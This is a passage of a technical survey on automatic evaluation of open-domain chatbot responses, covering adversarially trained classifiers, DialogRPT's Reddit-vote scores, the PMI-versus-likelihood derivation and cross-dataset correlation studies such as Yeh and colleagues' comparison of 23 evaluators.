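| Sampling | 0.372 | 0.679 |

The classifier misclassified sampled responses as human ten times as often as those from beam search, although the sampled responses were sometimes irrelevant or ungrammatical. One sampled response to a remark about testing how Sammy responds to conditioning was "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects". Beam search and greedy decoding tend to produce the same few safe phrases, which are easy to recognise. Sampled responses vary almost as much as human ones, so a classifier has to detect whether they make sense, which is harder.

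Li and colleagues added the check in the last column for this reason. They measure how accurately a second classifier can tell the chatbot's responses from random human ones, and low accuracy suggests the chatbot is fooling the first classifier through randomness. Even their chatbot, which they had trained to fool such a classifier, had an adversarial success of just 0.098. Yet when people compared single responses, they preferred the chatbot's to an earlier system's in 62% of comparisons and the earlier system's in 18%.

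*An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to close such loopholes during training. In each round, a copy of a chatbot is trained until it fools the classifier, and the classifier is then trained on the responses that fooled it. The classifier also keeps training on responses from earlier rounds, because otherwise it forgets them. Each round starts from the original chatbot, because a copy that has learned to fool the classifier with gibberish is hard to return to normal language. To discourage tricks that work in any context, the final score is the geometric mean of this classifier's score and that of a second classifier trained on random negatives.

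After about 30 rounds, the classifier's accuracy stayed above 75%. This is how it compared with a classifier that had trained once on DialoGPT's responses:

| Source of the machine responses | Trained once | Trained in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, greedy | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| DialoGPT, sampled | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3, greedy | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3, sampled | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| A turn copied from the context | 0.98 | 0.97 |

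The repeated training helped even with GPT-3's responses, which neither classifier had been trained on. Sampled responses were still the hardest case, as they had been for Li and colleagues.

A classifier that is better at detecting machine-written responses doesn't necessarily judge quality better. When asked "Why does anything exist?", GPT-3 answered that the question was beyond its capability to solve. That is a sensible reply, but the classifier is trained to count it as a failure because a machine wrote it. Mehri and Eskenazi's objection that human responses can be imperfect and some machine responses have no flaws applies to all these classifiers.

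### Votes and replies as labels: DialogRPT

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, looked for labels that distinguish good human responses from mediocre ones, and found them on Reddit. Their evaluator, DialogRPT, is a set of classifiers that start from DialoGPT and compute five sub-scores. Three of them predict how readers react to a comment:

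- **Updown** is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes.
- **Width** is the number of direct replies.
- **Depth** is the length of the longest chain of replies that follows.

The other two estimate whether a response is real or random and whether a person or DialoGPT wrote it. In all, the training data contain 133 million response pairs.

For the reader reactions, both comments in a pair answer the same post, appeared within an hour of each other, and differ in feedback by more than a set threshold. A comment with more downvotes than upvotes can only be the worse of the two. The network computes a number h for each comment, and training minimises

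loss = −log( exp(h₊) / (exp(h₊) + exp(h₋)) ),

where h₊ belongs to the comment with more feedback. The sub-score is 1 / (1 + exp(−h)), which lies between 0 and 1. If h₊ is 1 and h₋ is 0, the loss is 0.31 and the sub-scores are 0.73 and 0.50. Adding 3 to both numbers leaves the loss unchanged but turns the sub-scores into 0.98 and 0.95. As with RUBER's ranking loss, a score therefore means little on its own, and scores from different conversations may not be comparable.

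Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, give the formula that DialogRPT's code uses to join the sub-scores:

score = (updown + 0.48 × depth − 0.5 × width) × (real-or-random + human-or-machine) / 2.

Gao and colleagues fitted the weights in the first bracket to human choices. For each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written responses, five people picked the one they would rather send or receive. Width got a negative weight, which the team attributes to a preference for responses that don't address too broad an audience.

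The paper gives the reader-reaction scores for several replies to "I love NLP!", where NLP is natural language processing. The last column works out the first bracket of the formula:

| Response | Updown | Depth | Width | First bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Me too! | 0.171 | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.18 |
| Can anyone recommend a nice review paper? | 0.332 | 0.562 | 0.687 | 0.26 |
| Can you tell me how it works? | 0.348 | 0.696 | 0.644 | 0.36 |
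| Here's a free textbook (URL) in case anyone needs it. | 0.612 | 0.409 | 0.319 | 0.65 |

If the other two sub-scores for the textbook reply were 0.8 and 0.6, its final score would be 0.65 × 0.7, or about 0.45.

The second bracket is essential because the reader-reaction classifiers hardly measure relevance. They picked a real response over a random one only 51% to 53% of the time, close to chance. In their training pairs, both comments answered the same post, so relevance seldom separated the popular one from the unpopular one. A classifier trained only on random negatives picked the real response 84% of the time, but it chose the human response over DialoGPT's just 41% of the time, so it needed machine-written negatives as well.

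That human-or-machine check may work only under conditions similar to those in its training. The code page for Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT* reports about 98% accuracy on Reddit, with machine responses from DialoGPT. In 2021 tests by Gao and colleagues, the accuracy of a classifier trained on DialoGPT's responses fell to 81% when DialoGPT used greedy decoding and 46% when it used sampling.

### Popularity on a forum and quality in a conversation

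Votes depend on more than the comment itself. Early comments get more votes, an average comment in a busy forum can outscore an excellent one in a quiet forum, and existing votes influence later voters. DialogRPT's pairing rules account for forum size and reduce the effect of timing, but an hour is still a long head start in a fast discussion, and the rules can't remove the influence of earlier votes.

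These distortions may be smaller than they seem. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) found that the popularity of articles on Reddit and the technology site Hacker News reflected their quality better than expected. It defined quality as the relative number of votes an article would get if the site showed every article, without bias, to the same number of users. This definition corrects for unequal visibility, but it doesn't address whether a crowd's votes are the right measure for a conversation between two people.

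Two replies to "I love NLP!" suggest that upvotes are often a poor guide to what makes a good reply in private conversation. A link to a free textbook earns upvotes because it is useful to thousands of readers, and its "in case anyone needs it" addresses a group. "Me too!" adds nothing to a public thread, but it is a natural reply between friends. Gao and colleagues also list words typical of comments with little feedback, including "thanks", "awesome" and "lol", which in a private conversation show that someone is listening.

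Another problem is that width and depth count all replies equally, even though a comment that starts an argument or needs correcting can get as many replies as an interesting one. FED and FULL scores at least depend on the content of the follow-up.

In a test on the machine-written pairs, the reader-reaction scores alone predicted people's choice 63% of the time. Adding the other two classifiers raised this to 79%, compared with 54% for perplexity. Popularity therefore carried some information about preference, but the other two classifiers contributed much of the accuracy. The paper doesn't report how those two performed alone, so it is unclear how much the reader-reaction scores added.

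DialogRPT did much worse outside Reddit. Vasselli and colleagues found a Kendall correlation with overall human ratings of 0.02 on DailyDialog and 0.18 on Topical-Chat, compared with 0.35 and 0.49 for UniEval. They suggest that DialogRPT's training doesn't generalise to other kinds of conversation. Its correlation with human ratings may also be lower when calculated across responses to different contexts, since it learned from reader reactions only by comparing replies to the same post. This limitation would matter more for ranking chatbots by their average scores, as a 2023 contest did, than for choosing among several replies to one message, the use Gao and colleagues mainly intended.

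## What likelihood and classifier scores measure in theory

Under ideal conditions, a likelihood score and the score from a classifier trained on random negatives differ by one term, which depends on how common the response is in conversation generally. This term raises the likelihood scores of bland responses, and training on random negatives removes it. Both methods can still give a high score to a response that merely copies the previous turn.

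### The best possible classifier

Some classifiers, such as BERT-RUBER, learn with cross-entropy from equal numbers of real pairs and random negatives. Let p(r|c) be the probability that a person answers context c with response r, and let p(r) be the probability that a turn picked at random from all the conversations is r.

Suppose one particular pair makes up a share a of the real examples and a share b of the random ones. If the classifier gives the pair a score of s, the pair adds to the loss in proportion to

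−a log s − b log(1 − s).

The slope of this expression, −a/s + b/(1 − s), is zero at s = a/(a + b), and a short proof in *Controlling Dependence in Implicit Generative Models via Spread Mutual Information* (2026) shows that no other score does as well. Here a is p(c) × p(r|c) and b is p(c) × p(r). The factor p(c) cancels, so

best score = p(r|c) / (p(r|c) + p(r)).

The odds that the pair is real are s / (1 − s), which comes to p(r|c) / p(r). The logarithm of the odds is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the context and the response:

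log-odds = log p(r|c) − log p(r) = PMI(c, r).

If a reply is 20 times as common after John's movie proposal as it is in general, the best score is 20/21, or 0.95, and the PMI is log 20, or 3.0. If the context makes no difference, the PMI is 0 and the best score is 0.5, the score Mehri and Eskenazi expected USR's classifier to give "I don't know".

*Neural Methods for Point-wise Dependency Estimation* (Tsai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) derives the same result for any kind of paired data and corrects it for unequal numbers of real and random pairs. With k random negatives for every real pair, the log-odds become PMI − log k. The log k term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

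Some random negatives are good responses. The derivation treats these as ordinary samples from p(r), not labelling mistakes, so an evaluator that filters them out no longer estimates PMI. The derivation also depends on the loss, and doesn't apply to RUBER's ranking loss, which is zero for a pair once the gap between the two scores reaches the margin.

### The extra term in likelihood

Rearranging the formula for PMI gives the log-likelihood of a response:

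log p(r|c) = PMI(c, r) + log p(r).

The log-likelihood of a response given its context is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the two plus the log-probability of the response on its own. Pang and colleagues' coherence score is this log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens. Their fluency score estimates the second term, divided in the same way. If the same GPT-2 model computes both, raw coherence minus raw fluency estimates PMI per token.

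Here are three possible responses to John's last turn, "Let's go see a movie." The probabilities are invented, and each word or punctuation mark counts as one token.

| Response | Tokens | Probability after John's turn | Probability in general | Log-likelihood per token | PMI | Best classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | 4 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 125 | −1.15 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| The Turing film is out! | 6 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | −2.30 | 4.61 | 0.990 |
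| Let's go see a movie. | 6 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million | −1.04 | 7.60 | 0.9995 |

Excluding the copy, "I don't know" has the highest likelihood and the Turing reply has the highest PMI. John's proposal makes the Turing reply 100 times as probable as usual, but the reply is so rare that its likelihood is still low.

The copy scores higher than both responses on both measures. People seldom repeat a turn word for word, but John's exact sentence is so rare elsewhere that even if only one person in 500 repeated it, it would be 2,000 times as common after his turn as it usually is. Its PMI would fall below that of the Turing reply only if fewer than one person in 10,000 repeated it.

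Another weakness of PMI, which likelihood doesn't share, is that it doesn't penalize bad grammar. A garbled response such as "Movie see a go" has a low likelihood in any context. But if its probability is 1 in 10¹⁵ after John's turn and 1 in 10¹⁷ in general, its PMI is 4.61, the same as that of the Turing reply. Subtracting log p(r) removes the penalty for bad grammar along with the preference for common wording.

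### Why bland responses are so probable

Chatbots trained to maximise likelihood also favour generic responses. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues observed that such chatbots tend to answer "I don't know" whatever the input, and they blamed the likelihood objective. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) adds that dull responses resemble one another, unlike interesting ones.

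Suppose 5% of people answer John with something noncommittal, in one of five wordings, and 95% say something specific, in one of a million wordings. A specific answer is 19 times as likely as a noncommittal one. But each noncommittal wording has a probability of about 1 in 100, and each specific wording only about 1 in a million. A likelihood score measures the probability of the exact wording, so it ranks the noncommittal answers above the specific ones.

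Li and colleagues proposed choosing responses by mutual information instead. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) writes out one version of their objective which, apart from an adjustment for length, is

log p(r|c) − λ log p(r).

This is the log-likelihood when λ = 0 and PMI when λ = 1. In the example above, the Turing reply starts to score higher than "I don't know" when λ reaches about 0.68. Li and colleagues found that their method produced more varied responses and did better in human evaluations. That supports using PMI to choose among a chatbot's own candidate responses, which are mostly fluent already, but an evaluator may also have to score garbled responses.

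### What the derivation leaves out

The formula describes the best possible classifier, which a trained classifier only approximates. Training does little to make its estimates of high PMI values accurate. For a real pair, a score of 0.990 (a PMI of 4.6) produces a loss of 0.010, and a score of 0.9995 (a PMI of 7.6) produces a loss of 0.0005, so learning to distinguish the two reduces the loss by less than 0.01. A shortcut such as matching topic words may already bring the loss close to its minimum.

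The estimates get worse as the two classes become easier to separate. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that classifiers usually estimated such ratios well when the average log-ratio was below about 20, but were often badly wrong above that. In a simple test, exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly. The average log-ratio is probably below 20 for real versus random responses, but may be higher for real versus shuffled ones. A sentence of 15 different words can be put in 15! orders, and if only one of them makes sense, the log-ratio is log 15!, or about 28.

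Training also doesn't constrain the classifier's scores for kinds of responses that appear in neither class, such as garbled ones when all the negatives are randomly chosen responses. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) and *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) both attribute errors in an earlier estimation method to using classifiers on data unlike their training data. This kind of error may have contributed to BERT-RUBER's high score for the garbled response about a margin card, though a high PMI could also explain the score.

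Other negatives change the quantity that the classifier estimates. If the negatives for a context come from a distribution q(r|c), the best log-odds are

log p(r|c) − log q(r|c).

When q consists of shuffled responses, it contains the same words as the real responses, so the words' fit to the context largely cancels out and the score depends mainly on their order. This is consistent with MAUDE giving high scores to random turns when trained only on damaged text. PONE's harder negatives have a similar but milder effect, since a response gets less credit just for being on topic.

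When a chatbot writes the negative examples, the classifier's score for a response depends on how often people give it compared with how often the chatbot does. If the chatbot says "I don't know" in 10% of cases and people do so in 1%, an ideal classifier gives that response 0.01 / 0.11, or about 0.09. The classifier therefore penalises only the kinds of blandness that this chatbot overuses. If a chatbot responded exactly as people do, every response would get 0.5, whatever its quality. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a detector's estimate that a text was machine-written had a correlation of only 0.10 with human ratings of 300 texts, which was not statistically significant.

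### Human text is not the most probable text

A separate argument against likelihood comes from studies of how language models choose words. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages in passages of up to 200 tokens. They compared the results with human text by perplexity under the same model, and counted how many passages ended with a phrase repeated at least three times:

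| Source | Perplexity | Ended in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.7% |
| People | 12.38 | 0.3% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.4% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.2% |

Nucleus sampling draws each token from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95%. The text it produces has a perplexity close to that of human text, while beam search and greedy decoding produce far more predictable text. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text regularly contains less predictable words because people avoid stating the obvious. They also found that, for nearly all the phrases they tried, each repetition made the phrase more probable. GPT-2 may therefore overestimate how likely a person is to copy an earlier turn.

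Meister, Wiher and colleagues explain the pattern with information theory in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022). The information in a text is its negative log-probability, and a language model's entropy is the average information in the texts it generates. They propose that human-like text contains close to this average amount of information. A biased coin illustrates why the average differs from the most probable case. If heads has a probability of 0.6, the most probable sequence of ten flips is ten heads, at 0.6%. Each sequence with six heads has a probability of 0.12%, but there are 210 of them, so exactly six heads come up 25% of the time.

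To test the idea, Meister and colleagues had people rate over 3,000 English stories and news summaries, most of them machine-written. Texts within one standard deviation of the model's entropy got better ratings on average. Poorly rated stories tended to contain too little information, meaning they were too probable. Fewer than 5% of the texts fell on the improbable side, so the study provides little evidence on whether people also give worse ratings to text that is too improbable.

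These results undermine the rule that lower perplexity is always better, but they don't show that likelihood is useless. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations with a wide range of likelihoods. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell. If the continuations were 30 tokens long, as in the main experiment, this turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. Less than 0.5% of the text that GPT-2 produces by plain sampling is more probable than that, so the problem mostly affects text produced by search or optimisation.

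In the examples that Zhang and colleagues give, the two most probable continuations copy the opening they were supposed to continue. These have log-likelihoods of −14 and −23, while sensible continuations of the same openings have log-likelihoods of −74 and −86.

The argument may not fully apply to chat, because all three studies used stories, summaries or web text, and a short, predictable reply such as "Sure" is more acceptable in a conversation than in an article. People also don't always prefer human writing. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), ten annotators chose the human-written text only about half the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to prefer responses to which a language model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct.

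*A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) studies texts from models trained to score well with a reward model, a program that predicts human preferences. If the training has its ideal effect, a text's log-probability under the trained model equals its log-probability under the original model plus a multiple of its reward, apart from a constant. In a large sample of texts, the average of this sum is nearly fixed, so a sample with a higher average reward must have a lower average log-probability under the original model. This relation holds for averages over whole samples and can differ between single texts.

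### C-PMI: PMI from a language model

A language model can estimate PMI as the log-likelihood of the response given the context minus its log-likelihood without the context, log p(r). As in the fluency score, log p(r) is unreliable for short texts. In an extreme example from *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), a story consisting of the single word "Silence" had an average log-probability of −6.2 per token when scored without its writing prompt. Such a low log p(r) makes the PMI of a short response look too high.

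C-PMI, the scorer that Ren and colleagues built for FED, approximates the PMI of the context and the response, given that the follow-up f comes next:

log p(c, r, f) + log p(f) − log p(c, f) − log p(r, f).

C-PMI replaces each log-probability with its average per token. On the 455 FED examples, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.18 to 0.37 for engaging responses and from 0.02 to 0.18 for fluent ones. The average correlation across the eight qualities came close to the 0.26 of DynaEval, which Ren and colleagues describe as trained on human ratings. These results come from a single dataset, and C-PMI takes about twice as long to compute as the original scorer.

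Relevance surprisingly didn't improve, though PMI should measure it best. The averaging may be the cause. In a hypothetical example, the context has 80 tokens, the response 10 and the follow-up 5, and every token outside the response has a log-probability of −3. If the response's tokens have −4 with or without the context, the exact PMI is 0, but the averaged formula gives 0.56. If the context raises them from −4 to −3, the exact PMI is 10, and the averaged formula gives 0.67. An unusual response thus scores nearly as high as a relevant one. Positive follow-ups would cancel most of this error, but FED has none for relevance.

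### PMIScore: PMI from a small classifier

Guo, Huang and Kong (2026), in *PMIScore*, train a small network to output PMI itself. They want to measure engagement, and their opening example is a person who says "My presentation was a disaster" and hears that traffic was awful. A large language model, which they leave unchanged, reads the context and the response and turns them into one vector. The network converts this vector into a score s. Training minimises

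loss = −(average of s over real pairs) + (average of exp(s) over negative pairs).

For a pair with shares a and b as before, the loss is lowest when exp(s) = a/b, so s is the PMI. Guo and colleagues prove that the score approaches PMI as the number of examples grows, assuming the examples are independent and the vectors capture the meaning of the text.

The first test of PMIScore used artificial data with known PMI. The data consisted of 20 contexts and 20 responses, with a set probability for each combination, and a language model paraphrased the texts. When the contexts and responses formed topic groups, the correlation between the scores and the true PMI ranged from 0.47 to 0.81, depending on which language model produced the vectors.

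For real conversations, they trained on 3,000 pairs per language and compared the scores with human ratings of relevance for 375 English and 1,589 Chinese responses. The table averages their results over six language models. The first column gives the probability that a real response gets a higher score than a negative one.

| Method | Real ranked above negative, English | Spearman, English | Spearman, Chinese |
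|---|---|---|---|
| PMIScore | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| MINE | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| InfoNCE | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MEEP, a prompted language model | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

MINE and InfoNCE train the same network with other losses. MINE does almost as well, as expected, because its ideal score is PMI plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. InfoNCE compares responses only within the same context, so its constant can differ between contexts, which may explain its lower correlation across contexts. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary cross-entropy classifier, whose log-odds should also estimate PMI, so it is unclear whether the new loss improves on that older method.

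Guo and colleagues also state that copying the context adds no information, so a response that does this has a low PMI. They don't test this, and it doesn't follow from the definition, since PMI depends on how strongly the context and response are associated, not on whether the response is new. PMIScore might still give copies low scores because of its training data. Some of its negative examples are other turns from the same conversation (one in ten according to the main text, one in four according to the appendix). If some of these turns are already in the context, the network learns from copies labelled as bad. However, using negatives from the same conversation also means that the score is no longer exactly PMI.

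## Agreement with human ratings across datasets

An evaluator's correlation with human ratings on the dataset its developers first used to test it is a poor predictor of its correlation on other datasets. The broadest evidence comes from Yeh and colleagues, who ran 23 evaluators on ten rated datasets in 2021. No evaluator did well on all ten, and several that had performed well in their original papers had near-zero or negative correlations on other datasets.

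### Ten rated datasets

Twelve of the 23 evaluators are reference-free. The rest need a human-written reference, which only six of the datasets provide. Yeh and colleagues used the developers' own trained versions wherever they could, but had to train RUBER, BERT-RUBER and PONE themselves, on DailyDialog. In this table, the name in brackets is the evaluator or the team for which researchers collected the ratings:

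| Dataset | Rated items | Average words of context | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog (Pang) | 200 | 14 | An LSTM chatbot |
| DailyDialog (PredictiveEngage) | 600 | 12 | An LSTM chatbot, people |
| DailyDialog (GRADE) | 300 | 25 | A transformer chatbot, a retrieval chatbot |
| EmpatheticDialogues (GRADE) | 300 | 28 | A transformer chatbot, a retrieval chatbot |
| ConvAI2 (GRADE) | 600 | 23 | DialoGPT, another transformer chatbot, two retrieval chatbots |
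| PersonaChat (USR) | 240 | 98 | Three chatbots, people |
| Topical-Chat (USR) | 300 | 236 | A transformer chatbot with four settings, people |
| DSTC6 | 40,000 | 31 | Chatbots based on LSTMs |
| FED | 500 | 87 | Meena, Mitsuku, people |
| DSTC9 | 2,200 | 232 | Recent chatbots, including PLATO and DialoGPT |

Transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and GPT-2, usually write better responses than LSTMs. A retrieval chatbot picks its reply from a stored collection. ConvAI2 is a revised version of PersonaChat. DSTC6 and DSTC9 come from the Dialog System Technology Challenge, a series of research contests. The DSTC6 conversations come from Twitter. The items in DSTC9 are whole conversations, while FED has both conversations and single responses.

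### How far the correlations fall

These are the turn-level Spearman correlations for six evaluators on five of the datasets. A dagger marks values that don't differ significantly from zero.

| | DailyDialog (Pang) | DailyDialog (GRADE) | ConvAI2 (GRADE) | Topical-Chat (USR) | FED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 score | 0.764 | 0.020† | −0.010† | −0.123 | 0.125 |
| FED | 0.507 | 0.064† | −0.072† | −0.135 | 0.095 |
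| MAUDE | 0.364 | −0.073† | 0.304 | 0.083† | −0.094† |
| USR | 0.645 | 0.057† | 0.500 | 0.423 | 0.117 |
| USL-H | 0.537 | 0.093† | 0.457 | 0.340 | 0.189 |
| DialogRPT | 0.332 | 0.037† | 0.158 | 0.105† | −0.086† |

The first row falls from 0.764 to −0.123, but the two figures are for different scores. On its home dataset, the GPT-2 score is Pang and colleagues' coherence score alone. On the other datasets, Yeh and colleagues averaged it with two more of Pang and colleagues' scores, one for fluency and one for whether the chatbot contradicts itself. Either addition could have contributed to the fall.

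Likelihood itself seems to be part of the problem on Topical-Chat. Across the five systems in that dataset, the GPT-2 score had a Pearson correlation of −0.92 with human ratings but a Spearman correlation of only −0.20. A gap like that usually comes from a single outlier, which here is almost certainly the human responses, since they were rated far higher than the chatbot's. The GPT-2 score must have put them well below the chatbot's, as one would expect of an evaluator that gives higher scores to predictable text. This did not happen on PersonaChat, where the system-level Pearson correlation was 0.05.

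Older scores based on word overlap also did better on some datasets than their reputation suggests. METEOR, a relative of BLEU that also counts synonyms, had a correlation of 0.39 on Topical-Chat, higher than every evaluator in the table except USR. It reached 0.32 on the DSTC6 data, where none of the six exceeded 0.18, but only 0.01 on GRADE's DailyDialog responses. Yeh and colleagues suggest that word overlap can identify irrelevant replies from weak chatbots but is little help in ranking responses from better ones.

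### Why the correlations fall

Yeh and colleagues conclude that most evaluators do best on the data their developers first used. They suggest this is because developers often trained the evaluator on the same kind of conversations, and may also have designed it around patterns they noticed in the data and chosen its settings to suit that data. Mehri and colleagues add that such tuning is often inadvertent.

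MAUDE fits this account well. Its developers trained it on PersonaChat, and apart from the easy responses in Pang and colleagues' test, its only correlations of about 0.3 are on PersonaChat and the closely related ConvAI2. But training on similar data can't be the whole explanation. Each of the six evaluators has its highest correlation on one of the two DailyDialog datasets whose machine-written responses came from an LSTM chatbot. Even USR, which had never been trained on DailyDialog, did better there than on its own two datasets.

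The three DailyDialog datasets allow a cleaner comparison, because the conversations come from the same collection:

| | Pang | PredictiveEngage | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.645 | 0.640 | 0.057 |
| USL-H | 0.537 | 0.699 | 0.093 |
| DEB | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.363 |

USL-H was trained on DailyDialog, so unfamiliar topics can't explain its fall to 0.093. The contexts in GRADE's version are two turns long instead of one, a small difference. The largest known difference is in the chatbots that produced the responses. When a transformer or retrieval chatbot gives a bad response, it is more likely than an LSTM's to be a well-formed sentence that doesn't quite fit the context.

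USR's correlation with human ratings was 0.057 on GRADE's DailyDialog responses and 0.500 on its ConvAI2 responses. Noisy ratings are unlikely to explain the gap, because raters agreed about equally on both sets. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021) reports agreement of 0.42 for DailyDialog and 0.45 for ConvAI2.

DEB's correlation with human ratings fell less than the others' did. DEB is a version of BERT trained first on Reddit conversations and then on responses written by people, some relevant and some deliberately misleading. It had the highest correlation of all 23 evaluators on two of the three GRADE datasets, which suggests that good negative examples help with responses from better chatbots. However, its correlation on Topical-Chat was only 0.12.

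USR and USL-H also agreed more closely with human ratings on responses from retrieval chatbots than on responses from generative ones. The correlations were 0.42 and 0.15 for USR, and 0.33 and 0.16 for USL-H. Yeh and colleagues suggest that generated responses may be longer and more complex. Another possible reason is that these classifiers were trained on random negatives, which are replies people wrote for other conversations. A retrieved reply was also written for another conversation, so a bad one has the same fault the classifiers learned to detect.

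The effect of context length is the hardest to isolate. Yeh and colleagues grouped responses by context length and found that as contexts grew, correlations with human ratings fell for most BERT-based evaluators but rose for the three built on GPT-2 or DialoGPT. They think the BERT-based evaluators did worse because BERT was trained on short passages. But the longest contexts come from particular datasets, so they also differ from shorter ones in topics, chatbots and raters. The GPT-2 score also had its worst result on a dataset with long contexts, Topical-Chat, where they average 236 words.

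Combining evaluators slightly reduced the drops in agreement with human ratings across datasets. A plain average of all the evaluators' scores reached 0.47 on Topical-Chat and 0.53 on PersonaChat, slightly better than any single evaluator, but only 0.15 on GRADE's DailyDialog responses.

### Ranking whole chatbots

Developers often want to compare chatbots rather than individual responses, and system-level correlations matter more for that purpose. Many published system-level correlations are high, but some are nearly meaningless.

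GRADE's DailyDialog responses come from two chatbots, so an evaluator's system-level correlation with human ratings is exactly 1 if it ranks them in the right order and exactly −1 if it ranks them in the wrong order. An evaluator that ranked them at random would score 1 half the time. Of the 22 evaluators that Yeh and colleagues could test there, 9 scored 1.000 and 13 scored −1.000. MAUDE scored 1.000 despite a turn-level correlation of −0.07, while the GRADE evaluator scored −1.000 despite having one of the best turn-level correlations.

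DSTC6 and DSTC9 are more informative because they cover more chatbots. Yeh and colleagues give 11 systems for DSTC6 and 20 for DSTC9, but they seem to have swapped the numbers. Their significance results make sense only with 20 systems in DSTC6 and 11 in DSTC9. These are the system-level Spearman correlations:

| | DSTC6 | DSTC9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 score | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| FED | 0.32 | 0.39 |
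| MAUDE | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| USR | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| USL-H | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| DialogRPT | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Of these, only USL-H's correlation on DSTC9 differs clearly from zero. According to Mehri and colleagues, the DSTC9 organisers used USR and FED in their own evaluation.

FlowScore, which models how the content of a conversation develops from turn to turn, had the highest system-level correlation with human ratings on DSTC9, 0.90, but its correlation over single conversations was 0.14. System-level scores are averaged over about 200 conversations per chatbot, which removes most of the random error but not a bias towards one chatbot. On DSTC6, BERTScore, which compares a response with a reference using BERT vectors, had the highest turn-level correlation, 0.34, and a system-level correlation of 0.27.

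Ji and colleagues tested two of the evaluators on live conversations. Their ten chatbots were five models, each with and without a short description of a personality. Crowdworkers exchanged at least ten messages with a chatbot and then rated seven statements about the conversation on a scale from 0 to 100. These scores were highly repeatable, so rating noise can explain little of what follows. These are the Pearson correlations with the overall scores:

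| | Overall | Avoiding repetition |
|---|---|---|
| FED, medium DialoGPT | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| FED, large DialoGPT | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| USR | −0.23 | −0.71 |
| USR's context classifier alone | 0.05 | −0.69 |

BLEU-4's correlation with the overall scores was −0.88, so it ranked the chatbots almost in reverse. USR's result shows the risk of relying on small samples, because its system-level Spearman correlation had been 1.000 on GRADE's ConvAI2 responses, which come from four chatbots.

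USR and its context classifier also tended to favour the more repetitive chatbots. Repetitive chatbots reuse words from earlier in the conversation, and a classifier trained on random negatives may treat those words as a sign of relevance.

FED did better here than in most other tests, but with only ten chatbots, the 95% confidence interval around its correlation of 0.59 runs from about −0.06 to 0.89. Even that interval assumes the ten systems were independent, when they were five pairs. For ratings of how fun the conversation was, FED's correlation was −0.34 when it used one size of DialoGPT and 0.12 when it used the other.

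### A chatbot's own perplexity

All of these evaluators are separate from the chatbot whose responses they score. The chatbot's own perplexity has agreed better with human ratings at system level. Its best result is the close fit with human ratings across versions of Meena, both in live conversations and with contexts fixed in advance, where R² was 0.94 for the fixed contexts.

The conditions favoured agreement with human ratings. Adiwardana and colleagues varied the number of layers, the training time and other details, but they trained every version on the same conversations. They also generated every version's replies in the same way, by sampling 20 candidates at random and keeping the most probable one.

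The link between perplexity and human ratings weakens when the method of choosing replies changes. The best version of Meena scored 72% on the average of its sensible and specific response rates. Adding a filter and adjusting how the chatbot picked its words raised the score to 79%, closing about half the gap to the 86% that people reached, without changing the underlying model's perplexity.

The same paper gives an example of how a chatbot's most probable responses can be poor even when its perplexity is low. To "Why do you like the ocean?", beam search produced replies such as "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Random sampling produced more varied ones, including a reply about snorkelling and studying marine biology in Hawaii. The model gave all ten beam-search replies a higher length-normalised likelihood than any of the ten sampled ones.

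ConvAI2, a contest held in 2018, compared chatbots from different teams. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, describe how 23 teams entered and the organisers ranked them on three automatic measures. The first was perplexity on unseen human conversations. The second was how often the chatbot picked the real response out of 20 candidates, the other 19 being random. The third was F1, a measure of word overlap with the real response. Crowdworkers then talked with the chatbots of six of the top seven teams and rated how much they had enjoyed it, from 1 to 4:

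| Team | Automatic rank | Perplexity | Real response picked | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | 6 | – | 17.1% | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | 16.3 | 80.7% | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | 7 | – | 64.8% | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 5 | 29.9 | 13.8% | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 3 | 29.0 | – | 1.92 |
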